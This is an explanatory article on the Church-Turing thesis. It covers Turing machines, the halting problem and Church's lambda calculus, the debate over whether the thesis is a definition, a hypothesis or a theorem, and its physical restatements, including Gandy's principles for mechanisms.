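# The Church-Turing thesis: definition or empirical claim, and what it implies about replicating human behaviour

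## What does the Church-Turing thesis say?

According to the Church-Turing thesis, a very simple abstract device called a Turing machine can work out anything a person could work out by following a finite list of exact instructions with pencil and paper. The American logician Alonzo Church, in *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory* (1936), and the English mathematician Alan Turing, in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), arrived at the thesis independently and in very different terms. Logicians and computer scientists rely on it whenever they conclude that no method exists for solving some problem, because they have usually proved only that no Turing machine solves it.

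Since the 1980s, physicists, computer scientists and philosophers have used the same name for much stronger claims about machines in general and about every physical system, including brains. The 1936 thesis was not about any of these.

### Functions, methods and human computers

In mathematics, a function pairs each input with an output. Squaring, for example, pairs 3 with 9 and 4 with 16. Someone can get from 4 to 16 by multiplying, by adding four fours or by looking up the answer, so different procedures can compute the same function. Yes-or-no questions can also be expressed as functions. The function that pairs each whole number with 1 if it is prime and with 0 if it is not gives the answer to "is it prime?" for all of them.

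The thesis is about functions whose values a person can find by an effective method. Logicians also call such a method "mechanical" or "systematic", and none of these words has its everyday meaning here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for an effective method: it consists of a finite number of exact instructions; if carried out without error, it produces the result in a finite number of steps; a human being could carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil; and it demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity. Long multiplication meets these conditions, as does the truth-table test, which checks every combination of true and false to find out whether a formula built with "and", "or" and "not" is true whichever of its component statements are true. With thirty component statements, the table has more than a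 billion lines, but the test still qualifies because "in principle" ignores limits on a person's stamina, lifespan and supply of paper. An instruction such as "look for a neat proof" fails the fourth condition.

In 1936 the word "computer" meant a person who did numerical work by rote, and businesses, government offices and research establishments employed thousands of them. Turing designed his machine as an idealised description of such a clerk, and introduced it by comparing "a man in the process of computing a real number" to a machine with a finite number of conditions. He still used the word in this sense in 1947, when he said that an electronic computer he had designed would do the work of about 10,000 computers. When Turing called a number uncomputable, he meant that nobody working by fixed rules could write out its digits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that readers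 used to electronic computers have often mistaken such results for limits on every possible machine.

### The decision problem

Church and Turing were both working on the decision problem (in German, *Entscheidungsproblem*). It concerns first-order logic, a system for writing statements with "all", "some", "and" and "not" as formulas and deriving some formulas from others by fixed rules. The problem was to find an effective method that determines, for any formula, whether the rules allow a proof of it. In 1928 the German mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called it the main problem of mathematical logic, and they expected somebody to solve it.

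A mathematician who fails to find a proof can't conclude that none exists, but a decision method would always settle whether there is one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*, Hilbert's student Heinrich Behmann spoke of a "philosophers' stone" with which mathematicians could solve every problem put to them. Hilbert also wanted the method because contradictions had turned up in set theory, and it would let mathematicians check whether a system allows proofs of both a statement and its negation. Others doubted that such a method existed. The Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy remarked that it would end the work of mathematicians, and John von Neumann, who also thought the problem unsolvable, admitted in 1927 that he had no idea how to prove this.

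Producing a method is enough to show that one exists, but proving that none exists requires proving something about all possible methods, including those nobody has thought of. The informal idea of an effective method is too vague for such a proof, so Church and Turing each replaced it with an exact concept.

### A Turing machine at work

Turing's replacement consists of a tape, a scanner and a table of rules. The tape is endless and divided into squares, each either blank or bearing one symbol from a finite stock. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, the table gives a symbol to write or erase (or neither), a move of one square to the left or right (or none), and the next state. The machine halts when it reaches a state for which the table has no line.

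Here is a complete machine that adds one stroke to a row of strokes.

| State | Scanned square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stroke | move one square right | A |
| A | blank | print a stroke | Stop |

Suppose the tape has three strokes on it and the machine starts in state A on the leftmost one. It scans a stroke, so the first line of the table applies, and the machine moves right and stays in state A. It does the same on the second and third strokes. At the fourth step the scanned square is blank, so the second line applies, and the machine prints a stroke and halts with four strokes on the tape. This finite table of two lines computes the function *n* + 1 for every *n*.

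Adding two numbers is only slightly more complicated. Suppose the numbers are written as two rows of strokes with one blank square between them. In its first state, the machine moves right along the first row and fills the gap with a stroke. In its second state, it moves right until it passes the end of the second row, then steps back one square onto the last stroke. In its third state, it erases that stroke and halts. If the rows have two and three strokes, filling the gap makes six strokes, and erasing one leaves five. The machine's state is its only memory apart from the tape: being in the second state rather than the first means it has already filled the gap.

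A function is Turing-computable if a single Turing machine produces all its values in this way. Turing wrote mostly about numbers rather than functions. His machines started with a blank tape and ran for ever, printing the digits of a decimal or binary expansion one by one, and he showed that such machines can print π and *e*. The American logician Emil Post had nearly the same idea in the same year, but with a human worker in place of the machine. The worker moves along an endless row of boxes, marking and erasing strokes according to a fixed set of directions.

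### The universal machine

A table of rules is finite text, so it can be written on a tape. Turing devised a code that turns any table into a single whole number. The number for his first example, a four-state machine that prints 010101… forever, has 47 digits. He then wrote out the full table of a universal machine, a single Turing machine that prints the same sequence as any other machine when started on a tape containing that machine's coded table.

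The universal machine does this by keeping a record of the other machine's complete situation, meaning the symbols on its tape, the square it is scanning and its state. The coded table stays at the beginning of the tape, and the record is written further along. The universal machine compares the recorded state and scanned symbol with the lines of the table until it finds the line that matches. It then writes a new record with the change that line prescribes, and starts again from there. A clerk could do all of this, since it only involves copying, comparing and marking.

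Changing the text on the universal machine's tape gives it a different job, with no change to the machine itself. Almost all modern digital computers follow this plan. Their memory holds both instructions and data, and a mechanism reads the instructions and carries them out. If Turing was right about what a clerk can do by rule, the universal machine can carry out every effective method.

### Functions that no Turing machine computes

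Since every table has a code number, the Turing machines can be listed one after another. Functions can't all be listed this way, even if we consider only those that assign 0 or 1 to each whole number. Given any list of such functions, *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃ and so on, we can define a new function by *g*(*n*) = 1 − *f*ₙ(*n*). It differs from *f*₁ at the input 1, from *f*₂ at the input 2, and in general from *f*ₙ at the input *n*, so it is not on the list. There are therefore more functions than Turing machines, so some functions can't be computed by any machine.

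Turing noticed that this style of argument seems to produce a contradiction when applied to the computable sequences of 0s and 1s. These sequences form a list, because each has a machine. Flipping the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second, and so on gives a sequence that it seems anyone could compute by rule, yet it is not on the list. His answer was that no machine can follow this rule. Many tables yield no endless sequence, because their machines get stuck or keep moving without printing more digits, and these tables must be removed to make the list. He proved that no machine can pick them all out. If one could, we could build a machine that goes through the code numbers in order, finds the tables that do yield endless sequences, and copies one digit from each sequence. It would eventually reach its own number, where its instructions amount to "work out the digit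 you are about to print, and print it", and it would never get past that point.

Most textbooks now present the result in terms of halting. Writers commonly credit this version to Turing, but it goes back to the logician Martin Davis in the 1950s. Let the halting function *h*(*m*, *n*) be 1 if the *m*th Turing machine eventually halts when started on the input *n*, and 0 if it runs for ever. Suppose some Turing machine H computes this function. By adding a few lines to H's table, we can build another machine, D, which takes a number *n*, copies it, and runs H on the pair (*n*, *n*) to find out whether the *n*th machine halts on its own number. If H's result is 0, D halts. If the result is 1, D moves right along the tape for ever.

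D is a Turing machine, so it has a place in the list, say the *d*th. Given the input *d*, D either halts or runs for ever. If it halts, then *h*(*d*, *d*) is 1, but D was built to run for ever when that value is 1. If it runs for ever, then *h*(*d*, *d*) is 0, but D was built to halt when that value is 0. Both cases are contradictory. We assumed only that H exists, so H does not exist.

The function *h* has a definite value for every pair, because every machine either halts on a given input or does not. For any single pair, a trivial machine gives the right answer, either the one that just prints 1 or the one that just prints 0. But no one machine gives the right answer for all pairs. The universal machine can run the *m*th machine on *n* and report if it halts, but while the run continues, we cannot tell from the time elapsed alone whether it will ever halt.

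To settle the decision problem, Turing first showed that no Turing machine can determine, for every machine table, whether the machine it describes will ever print a 0. He then described how to write, for any given machine, a formula of first-order logic that is provable exactly when that machine prints a 0 at some point. A machine that could decide provability could therefore also decide whether any given machine ever prints a 0, so no machine can decide provability. This result is mathematical, but concluding that no effective method solves the decision problem, contrary to Hilbert's hopes, also requires the thesis that a Turing machine can do whatever a clerk can do by rule.

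### Church's route

Church published the same negative answer a few months earlier, without using machines. He used the λ-calculus (lambda-calculus), a notation for functions in which the one essential operation is substitution. The expression λ*x*.*M* stands for the function that takes *x* to *M*, and applying it to something means replacing *x* with that thing throughout *M*. Numbers are also expressions: 1 is λ*ab*.*a*(*b*), 2 is λ*ab*.*a*(*a*(*b*)), and in general the number *n* applies *a* to *b* *n* times. The formula λ*nab*.*a*(*n*(*a*, *b*)) adds one. Applied to 2, it becomes λ*ab*.*a*(2(*a*, *b*)). The inner part, 2(*a*, *b*), works out as *a*(*a*(*b*)), so the result is λ*ab*.*a*(*a*(*a*(*b*))), which is 3. The machine with the two-line table also added one, using strokes. A function is λ-definable if some formula turns the expression for each input into the expression for the right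 output in this way.

Church's other notion was that of a recursive function, which he adapted from the logicians Kurt Gödel and Jacques Herbrand. A function is recursive if a finite set of equations determines it, so that each of its values can be derived by substituting numbers for variables and equals for equals. For example, if S(*x*) is the number after *x*, two equations define addition: *x* + 1 = S(*x*), and *x* + S(*y*) = S(*x* + *y*). Since 2 is S(1), 2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2)) = 4.

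Church proposed to define the effectively calculable functions of positive integers as the recursive functions or, equivalently, the λ-definable ones. He also showed that no recursive function determines, for every formula of the λ-calculus, whether its substitutions can ever end, a problem closely related to the halting problem. The argument, as outlined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and the Church-Turing Thesis*, is also diagonal. It lists all the formulas whose substitutions end, then defines a function whose value at *n* is one more than the number that the *n*th formula yields for *n*, or 1 if it yields no number. If the problem were solvable, this function would have a formula that both belongs on the list and differs from every formula on it.

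That the recursive functions and the λ-definable functions are the same functions is a theorem of Church and his student Stephen Kleene. Turing, who learned of Church's proposal while preparing his own paper, added an appendix with a proof that λ-definability and computability by his machines coincide as well. For functions of positive integers, then, all three notions pick out one and the same class. (Turing's covers more, since he also dealt with real numbers.)

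The notions agree because the steps of each can be carried out in the others. Substitution in a formula consists of copying and erasing symbols by rule, so one can write a Turing machine table that does it. In the other direction, Church used a method of Gödel's to turn formulas into numbers. He gave each symbol a number, and a formula whose symbols have the numbers *p*, *q* and *r* becomes 2 to the power *p*, times 3 to the power *q*, times 5 to the power *r*, with further primes for longer formulas. Each step in manipulating formulas then becomes an operation on whole numbers, which equations can describe. The successive situations of a Turing machine can be treated the same way.

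These equivalences are facts about exact notions, not about what human clerks can do. The thesis is the further claim that the class contains every function a person could calculate by an effective method. The converse is easy, because a table of rules is a set of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper. Church proposed his version as a definition, while Turing called his a contention. Logicians still disagree about how strongly the agreement between the two versions supports the thesis. Kleene introduced the names "Church's thesis" in 1952 and "Church-Turing thesis" in 1967.

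### Five claims under one name

Neither Church nor Turing left evidence that he would have accepted the broader claims now named after them. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, distinguish several of these claims. The modest physical thesis covers physical systems that compute, and the bold one covers every finite physical system, whether or not anyone would say it computes. The total thesis also covers every question about a system's behaviour. The bold and total theses differ for an idealised universal Turing machine, because another machine can simulate each of its steps, but no machine can determine, for every input, whether it will ever halt.

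The bold and total theses each entail the modest one. None of the three is equivalent to the original thesis. A device that computed the halting function by some exotic physical process would refute the modest thesis but not the original, because no clerk would have done the calculation. The extended thesis is about how long a Turing machine takes to simulate another computer. It allows the Turing machine to toss coins (such a machine is "probabilistic") and limits the slowdown to a polynomial one, so if the other computer takes *t* steps, the Turing machine needs at most about *t* to some fixed power.

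| Name | The claim | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Original thesis | Every function that a person could calculate by an effective method is Turing-computable. | A human clerk |
| Modest physical thesis | Every function computed by a physical computing system is Turing-computable. | Computing machines |
| Bold physical thesis | A universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any stated accuracy. | All finite physical systems |
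| Total thesis | A universal Turing machine can answer every question about the behaviour of any physical system, to any stated accuracy. | Questions about physical systems |
| Extended thesis | An ordinary (probabilistic) Turing machine can simulate any realistic computer with at most a polynomial slowdown. | Speed |

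## Is the thesis a definition, a hypothesis or a theorem?

Church and Turing's conclusion that no method solves Hilbert's decision problem depends on the thesis. Logicians have never fully agreed on whether the thesis is a definition, a hypothesis or a theorem, so they disagree about what would support it.

### Church's definition and Post's objection

Church presented his version of the thesis as a definition. Mathematicians had been stating problems in terms of a "somewhat vague intuitive notion" of calculability, and he proposed an exact notion to replace it. Church (1936) also called it a definition in *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem*, where he applied his result to Hilbert's problem. He still thought the choice needed reasons, and he gave them "so far as positive justification can ever be obtained" for matching a formal definition to an intuitive notion.

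One of his reasons concerned calculation inside a system of symbolic logic, where a person derives each value of a function as a theorem. Church argued that such a system is usable only if a person can apply each of its rules by an effective method. He took this to mean that each rule is recursive, and from this he proved that every function calculable in the system is recursive too. But the assumption that effective steps are always recursive is very close to what he was trying to establish. Szabó (2017), in *Human and Machine Computation*, calls the argument "subtly circular". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument is not circular, but a crucial step has too little support. Church knew this was the weak point, and remarked in a footnote that without some such interpretation it was hard to see how the notion of an algorithm could have an exact meaning.

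Calling the thesis a definition also means that Church's theorem no longer answers Hilbert, who was asking about methods in the ordinary sense. If "effectively calculable" simply means "recursive", the theorem is about effective calculability only by stipulation. The Hungarian logician László Kalmár added in 1959 that someone might one day describe a function outside Church's class whose values people can nevertheless calculate. Such a function would refute the thesis, which could not happen if the thesis were a definition.

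In a footnote to *Finite Combinatory Processes*, Emil Post (1936) had already objected to treating the thesis as a definition. To "mask this identification under a definition", he wrote, hides a fundamental discovery about "the mathematicizing power of Homo Sapiens" and "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". He called the identification a working hypothesis, though he granted that Church and others had already taken it well beyond that stage. To verify it, he planned to describe wider and wider kinds of step-by-step procedure and show that each one reduces to his worker marking and erasing strokes in a row of boxes. If this kept succeeding, the hypothesis would become a "natural law", and he thought only then could Church's result count as a result about all methods of solving problems. Post saw the subject as what one species can do in mathematics, and De Mol (2013), *Generating,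 solving and the mathematics of Homo Sapiens*, takes part of its title from his phrase.

Turing thought that any argument for his own version had to be an appeal to intuition, and was therefore "rather unsatisfactory mathematically". In a 1954 article about puzzles for general readers, he proposed that every puzzle corresponds to a puzzle of one standard type, in which the player replaces strings of symbols with other strings according to fixed rules. He called this statement "something between a theorem and a definition", and said that propaganda suited it better than proof. In his view, the statement is a theorem to the extent that we already know what counts as a puzzle, and to the extent that we don't, it is a definition that tells us. In a manuscript he compared the phrase "systematic method" to the word "vegetable", which everyone understands well enough until asked whether it covers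 tomatoes, coal or streptococci. Anyone who wants to prove that no systematic method exists has to decide what counts in every such case.

Gödel was harder to convince. When Church suggested to him, around 1934, that λ-definability could serve as the definition of effective calculability, he called the idea "thoroughly unsatisfactory". He wasn't sure at the time that his own recursive functions captured it either. He suggested writing down axioms for its generally accepted properties and seeing what followed. Turing's paper changed his mind, and he later described Turing's analysis as correct "beyond any doubt". In a draft from the late 1930s, he gave the reason that someone could build a machine with a finite number of parts to calculate any recursive function.

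### Turing's analysis of the clerk

Turing begins with a person who writes symbols on paper ruled into squares "like a child's arithmetic book". He asks which features of this activity affect the result, leaves out the rest, such as the person's need to eat and sleep, and describes a machine that has the features he kept.

Turing first replaces the page with a tape one square wide, remarking only that two dimensions are not essential to computing. Robin Gandy, his only doctoral student, complained that Turing argued this "much too briefly". Laying a page's rows end to end can put squares that were one above the other far apart. A machine can still get from one to the other by counting squares, which takes longer but doesn't change what it can eventually compute.

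Next, the clerk, like the machine, uses only finitely many different symbols. If there were infinitely many, Turing argues, some would differ so slightly that the clerk couldn't tell them apart. This is a mild restriction, because a string of existing symbols can always replace a new one, as a string of digits represents a large number.

The clerk can also take in at most some number B of squares at one moment, and has to look again to see more. Turing's example is a reference to Theorem 157767733443477 in a very long mathematical paper. To check that an earlier theorem is the right one, the reader has to compare the two numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking the figures off in pencil. When the clerk looks elsewhere, the new squares lie within a fixed distance, L squares, of ones he was just looking at. Turing therefore describes a machine that scans B squares at once and can shift its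 view by up to L squares.

The symbols the clerk is looking at and his "state of mind" alone determine what he does next and his next state of mind. Turing assumes that only finitely many states matter because, much as with symbols, if there were infinitely many, some would be so close that the clerk would confuse them. The machine has one internal state for each state of mind. Finally, Turing breaks the clerk's work into steps too simple to divide further, and the machine works in the same steps. In one step the clerk changes at most one symbol, on a square he is looking at, or moves his attention, and he may also change his state of mind.

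The remaining difference between this machine and an ordinary Turing machine is that the ordinary one scans a single square and moves one square at a time. If there are ten symbols and the clerk takes in five squares at a glance, the squares can show 100,000 different strings. An ordinary machine reads the five squares one after another and records what it has read by entering a different state for each possibility. It needs many more states, but still finitely many, so its table is finite.

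Turing argues that notes, which are only symbols on paper, can do everything a clerk's states of mind do in a calculation. This is his answer to the suspicion that a state of mind can do more than a setting of levers and wheels. He imagines a clerk who gets up after every step and comes back later to do the next. Before leaving, the clerk writes a note that tells him enough to carry out one step and write the next note. One can also reply that a state of mind, however rich, affects the calculation only through what the clerk does when he sees each possible string. That is a finite list, and the lists for all the states together form a table of rules.

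### What the analysis proves

Turing's reasoning shows that a Turing machine can compute whatever a clerk can, provided the clerk meets certain conditions. Gandy said that Turing had outlined the proof of a theorem, and the logician Wilfried Sieg has since stated the theorem exactly, with three conditions. Boundedness means that there is a fixed limit on the number of configurations the clerk can recognise at a glance. Locality means that he changes only what he can recognise at a glance. Determinacy means that what he recognises fixes his next step. Szabó stresses that this theorem is not the thesis. To get from the theorem to the thesis, we also have to accept that everyone who follows an effective method meets these conditions, which Turing did not prove.

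Despite his praise, Gödel came to doubt one of Turing's assumptions. In 1972 he wrote that Turing had disregarded the fact that mind "is not static, but constantly developing", so that the number of distinguishable states might grow without limit. Israel (2002), in *Reflections on Godel's and Gandy's Reflections on Turing's Thesis*, discusses this alongside Gandy's separate worry about machines that change many symbols at once. Both worries leave room for ways of computing that don't break down into Turing's simple steps.

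Gödel found a real weakness in Turing's analysis. Turing gives very little argument that infinitely many states of mind would have to include some that a person confuses, and Szabó reports that many scholars consider this the weakest part of the analysis. But the objection has less force against the original thesis, which concerns only effective methods. A clerk following an effective method has a finite list of instructions from the start, and they require no insight. If his understanding deepens halfway through and he begins to do things the instructions don't cover, he is no longer following the method. Gödel's remark does more damage to the much stronger claim that Turing machines can match everything mathematicians might come to do over time.

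The logician Georg Kreisel accused Turing of assuming what he had to prove, because Turing takes it for granted that the clerk passes mechanically from one state of mind to the next. As Szabó points out, Kreisel understood the thesis as a claim about all human mathematical reasoning. But Turing's clerk proceeds mechanically because Turing chose to study a person working by rote. Kreisel's complaint would be fair against anyone who used the same conditions to argue that the whole mind is mechanical.

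### Does agreement between formalisms count as evidence?

Textbooks usually skip Turing's analysis and support the thesis by pointing out that λ-definability, recursiveness, Turing machines, Post's systems and several later formalisms all pick out the same functions. Church already cited the agreement between his two definitions in their favour, and Gandy called this "the argument by confluence". In 1946 Gödel was impressed by a closely related fact, that what a mathematician can compute does not depend on the formal language he uses, whereas what he can prove or define does.

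The weakness of the argument is that equivalent notions are either all right or all wrong. Kreisel asked, "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" The subject had already had one false start, with the primitive recursive functions. These are the functions that can be built from very simple ones, such as adding 1, by plugging functions into each other and by defining a function's value at 0 and then each further value from the one before. Multiplication is an example: *x* × 0 = 0, and *x* × (*y* + 1) = (*x* × *y*) + *x*. The class, introduced in 1923, contains practically every function in ordinary arithmetic, and it might have seemed to contain every function that people can calculate.

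In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described one that it doesn't contain. Textbooks use a simplified version, with three rules:

*A*(0, *n*) = *n* + 1
*A*(*m* + 1, 0) = *A*(*m*, 1)
*A*(*m* + 1, *n* + 1) = *A*(*m*, *A*(*m* + 1, *n*))

Anyone can follow these rules. To find *A*(2, 1), for instance, we need *A*(1, *A*(2, 0)). Since *A*(2, 0) = *A*(1, 1) = 3, this is *A*(1, 3), which is 5. Each fixed *m* gives a primitive recursive function of *n*: for *m* = 1 it adds 2 to *n*, for *m* = 2 it doubles *n* and adds 3, and for *m* = 3 it grows exponentially. *A*(4, 2) has 19,729 digits. One can prove that for every primitive recursive function *f* there is some *m* such that *f*(*n*) is smaller than *A*(*m*, *n*) for all *n*. If *A*(*n*, *n*) were primitive recursive, then for some *m* it would be smaller than *A*(*m*, *n*) for all *n*. Taking *n* = *m* would make *A*(*m*, *m*) smaller than itself, so *A*(*n*,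 *n*) is not primitive recursive.

This could not happen to the Turing-computable functions in the same way. A clerk can list the definitions of all the primitive recursive functions, and every definition on the list gives a value for every input. He can therefore calculate a function that isn't on the list by adding one, for each *n*, to the *n*th function's value at *n*. This method fails for Turing machines because no machine can pick out the tables that give a value for every input. Logicians count this failure as evidence for the thesis, and it seems better evidence than the number of formalisms.

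The origins of the formalisms also matter. As Szabó describes it, Gödel, Church, and Hilbert and his collaborator Paul Bernays all studied calculation as derivation inside a formal calculus, so they could all have made the same mistake. Turing started from what a person at a desk can see, remember and write down, and he arrived at the same functions. Both approaches would have had to contain the same mistake, which is still possible. Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich, two computer scientists who think the thesis needs a proof, point out that Newton's mechanics went unrefuted for much longer than the thesis has.

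### Attempts to prove the thesis

Stephen Kleene thought that nobody could prove the thesis, because one of the two notions it equates, effective calculability, is vague. The logician Elliott Mendelson replied in 1990 that the easy half of the thesis, that people can effectively calculate every recursive function, involves the same vague notion, yet everyone accepts a simple argument for it. A person can calculate the basic functions, and each way of combining calculable functions gives another calculable function. Mendelson called that argument "as clear a proof as I have seen in mathematics".

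Mendelson's example shows that informal notions don't rule out proof, but the thesis is harder to prove than its converse. For the converse, we only have to recognise some particular procedures as effective, and nobody disputes those. The thesis is about every effective method, including the ones nobody has thought of, so to prove it we have to say what the limits of the notion are. The philosopher Janet Folina has a different objection. Mathematicians normally accept an argument as a proof only if they believe that someone could in principle write it out in an axiomatic system, and she argues that Mendelson has not shown that there are proofs of any other kind.

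Several people have tried to supply the axioms that Gödel had in mind. Sieg developed his conditions into a general set of axioms for computing systems and proved that a Turing machine can simulate any system that satisfies them. Accounts differ on whether this proves the thesis. Copeland and Shagrir list him among those who say that a tightened form of Turing's argument proves it. Szabó, whose dissertation Sieg supervised, compares the axioms to those for groups in algebra, because they describe a kind of structure but leave open whether effective calculation has it.

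Dershowitz and Gurevich went further in 2008 and announced a proof of Church's thesis from four axioms. The first requires an algorithm to have states, including starting states, and a rule that leads from each state to the next. The second requires each state to be a logical structure, meaning a collection of objects with operations on them. The third limits each step to a bounded part of the state, which a fixed set of expressions picks out. The fourth allows only undeniably computable operations, such as school arithmetic, in the starting states. Without this axiom, an algorithm could start with the halting function as a basic operation and compute it in one step. Dershowitz and Gurevich derive from these axioms that every numerical function such an algorithm computes is recursive.

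Critics have attacked both the derivation and the axioms. The proof ends with the remark that anyone could rewrite algorithms of this kind in a standard programming language, and in a footnote the two compare the missing details to an undergraduate exercise. Sieg answered that this may be true of any one algorithm, but that claiming it for all of them is itself a version of Church's thesis. Szabó finds the list of permitted starting operations rather ad hoc. The proved statement also doesn't mention effective calculability, so it becomes Church's thesis only if the algorithms it covers include every effective method.

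Gurevich (2025), in *Basic interactive algorithms*, defends the proof in a dialogue. Peter Shor, who discovered the fast quantum factoring method, had objected that the axioms are "actually false in the real world" because they leave out probabilistic and quantum computation. Gurevich replies that Shor has the wrong thesis in mind. He and Dershowitz claim to have proved the thesis as logicians understood it from the 1930s to the 1950s, when an effective calculation was deterministic by definition. This answers Shor's objection. Gurevich then says that readers do not have to justify the axioms themselves, because there is little doubt that classical algorithms satisfy the first three. He may well be right, but he supports this with the plausibility of the axioms and the experience of people who have used the framework, which is the kind of support the thesis already had.

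The philosopher Saul Kripke argued for the thesis in a different way in 2013. He argues that a calculation is a kind of deduction. If the instructions are to put 2 in a memory location and then add 3 to the number there, it follows logically that the location will contain 5. He then assumes that every mathematical deduction can be expressed in first-order logic. This assumption is known as "Hilbert's thesis", misleadingly, because Hilbert thought that mathematics also needed stronger logic. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any conclusion that follows from premises in first-order logic has a formal proof. Turing had described a machine that goes through all possible proofs in order. It can compute a function by running until it reaches a proof that the function has a particular value for the given input.

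Every step after the second is a theorem. But to Copeland and Shagrir, Hilbert's thesis is as much an appeal to intuition as the thesis Kripke wanted to prove from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that axiomatic proofs convince only people who accept that the axioms give a satisfactory account of effective calculability, which is another unproved thesis of much the same sort. Still, the proofs require a doubter to say which axiom a person could violate while following fixed rules, or which deduction can't be put into first-order logic, rather than just say that there might be other methods.

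### What a counterexample would look like

Refuting the original thesis would require a finite set of instructions that a person can follow without insight, and a proof that no Turing machine computes the function those instructions calculate. A person's correct answers would not be enough. If someone correctly told us whether each of a thousand Turing machines halts, a machine with those thousand answers written into its table could do the same.

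Turing discussed a case close to this. No machine can print the sequence whose *n*th digit records whether *n* is the code number of a machine that goes on printing digits forever. He wrote that people might be able to calculate any given number of its digits, but that after a certain point they would need "an essentially new method" to continue. This would not contradict his thesis, because an effective method is one list of instructions for the whole sequence.

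Copeland and Shagrir mention attempted counterexamples by Kalmár and, more recently, Doukas Kapantais, but the thesis has survived them. Kreisel proposed a test case, a rule that refers to the meaning of proofs. It applies to a version of arithmetic in which a proof that some number has a property is supposed to provide such a number. Given a formal proof of this kind, the rule is to think through the proof it represents and write down the number it provides. No Turing machine can follow this instruction as it stands. Kreisel later wrote that logicians had found an equivalent mechanical definition within two years, although Szabó did not find one in the place Kreisel cites. Even if logicians had found none, defenders of the thesis would have asked whether thinking a proof through counts as working without insight. A dispute about a counterexample could easily turn into a dispute about what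 "effective" means, as Turing's comparison with vegetables suggests.

Part of Turing's case for the thesis rests on facts about people. He wrote that the justification for his definition lies in the fact "that the human memory is necessarily limited", and he based his limits on symbols and attention on what people can tell apart at a glance. Copeland and Shagrir conclude that the axioms cannot be proved mathematically if they are true only because of contingent human limitations. On another reading, the limits are part of the idea of an effective method, so a person without them would not be following one. The thesis would then be conceptual analysis rather than an empirical claim, and no discovery about human beings could count against it.

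Even on the first reading, the thesis depends on very little about people. Turing's argument needs only some limit, however high, on how many squares a clerk can take in at a glance and how many symbols the clerk can tell apart. A Turing machine could still do the work of a clerk who could take in a million squares and tell a billion symbols apart. The argument would fail only if someone had an unlimited ability, and no experiment could establish that, since a test can present only finitely many squares and symbols.

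## Can the thesis be restated as a claim about physical systems?

Turing's argument depends on the limits of a human clerk working with pencil and paper. The clerk changes one symbol at a time, but a machine can change thousands at once. Robin Gandy later remarked that it is "by no means obvious" that the clerk's limits apply to mechanical devices, and that Turing never claimed they did. Many writers have still stated the thesis as a claim about machines, and since 1985 physicists have extended it to all of nature.

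### From clerks to machines

The vocabulary made it easy to restate the thesis as a claim about physical machines. Logicians use "mechanical" as a synonym for "effective". When Elliott Mendelson wrote in 1964 that Turing's machines could perform any "mechanical" computing procedure, he was stating the original thesis, but a reader could take him to mean any procedure that any machine might carry out. "Computable" is ambiguous in the same way. George Boolos and Richard Jeffrey wrote in a textbook that certain functions are uncomputable "by any past, present, or future real machine". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this is true if it means that no machine can find the values by an effective method. It doesn't follow that no machine could produce them in some other way.

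Many computer science textbooks now state the thesis without mentioning people, as the claim that a Turing machine can solve any problem for which there is an algorithm. Computer scientists now study algorithms in which many processors work at once, and even ones that enzymes or slime moulds carry out. A Turing machine can't perform steps such as binding an enzyme, but it may still be able to calculate which output goes with each input. Copeland and Shagrir therefore state this version of the thesis in terms of input-output functions.

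Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued that the thesis covers machines. In 1980 he described Turing machines, recursive functions and the other equivalent formalisms as a "large zoo of different formulations of maximal classes of machines". Since they all lead to the same input-output functions, he concluded that there is a most general kind of machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "equivalence fallacy", because these formalisms are analyses of what a person can do by following rules. Ten studies with the same result for how fast a person can run would not show how fast a car can go. The objection is fair for the formalisms of 1936, but Newell's inference would be stronger if one of his formalisms had been developed by thinking about machines.

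### Gandy's four principles

Gandy's *Church's Thesis and Principles for Mechanisms* restates the thesis as the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a machine can calculate. Gandy called this "Thesis M" and was probably the first to separate it explicitly from Turing's thesis. He also saw that it isn't true of every imaginable machine. In a world that obeyed Newton's mechanics exactly, a machine could contain rigid rods of any length and messengers travelling at any speed, so there would be no limit on how much could influence a single step.

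Gandy therefore argued for a narrower claim about what he called discrete deterministic mechanical devices. Such a device goes through a sequence of separate states, each of which determines the next. He assumed that the device's parts can't be smaller than some minimum size and that no effect travels faster than light. These assumptions led him to four principles, which he stated in the language of set theory.

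Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018), in *Zuse's thesis, Gandy's thesis, and Penrose's thesis*, explain the principles using the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. The game uses a grid of cells, each either on or off. At every tick, all the cells update at once, following the same few rules. For example, a cell that is on goes off if fewer than two of its neighbours are on.

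| Gandy's principle | What it requires | In the Game of Life |
|---|---|---|
| I. Form of description | A collection of possible states, and a rule that leads from each state to the next | The patterns on the grid, and the rules of the game |
| II. Limited hierarchy | Parts may consist of smaller parts, and those of still smaller ones, but only up to a fixed level of complexity | A pattern is just a list of pairs of cells |
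| III. Unique reassembly | A limited number of types of basic part, which fit together in only one way to make a given state | Pairs such as on-off and on-on |
| IV. Local causation | What happens to a part in one step depends only on a limited neighbourhood | A cell and its eight neighbours |

Gandy considered the fourth principle the most important, and it is the one that rests on his assumptions about physics. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. If a machine takes one step every nanosecond, anything that affects a part during a step must be within 30 centimetres of it. If every part takes up at least a cubic millimetre, at most about 113 million parts fit within that distance. That limit stays the same however big the machine grows. In Turing's analysis, the limit on how many squares a clerk can take in at a glance serves the same purpose.

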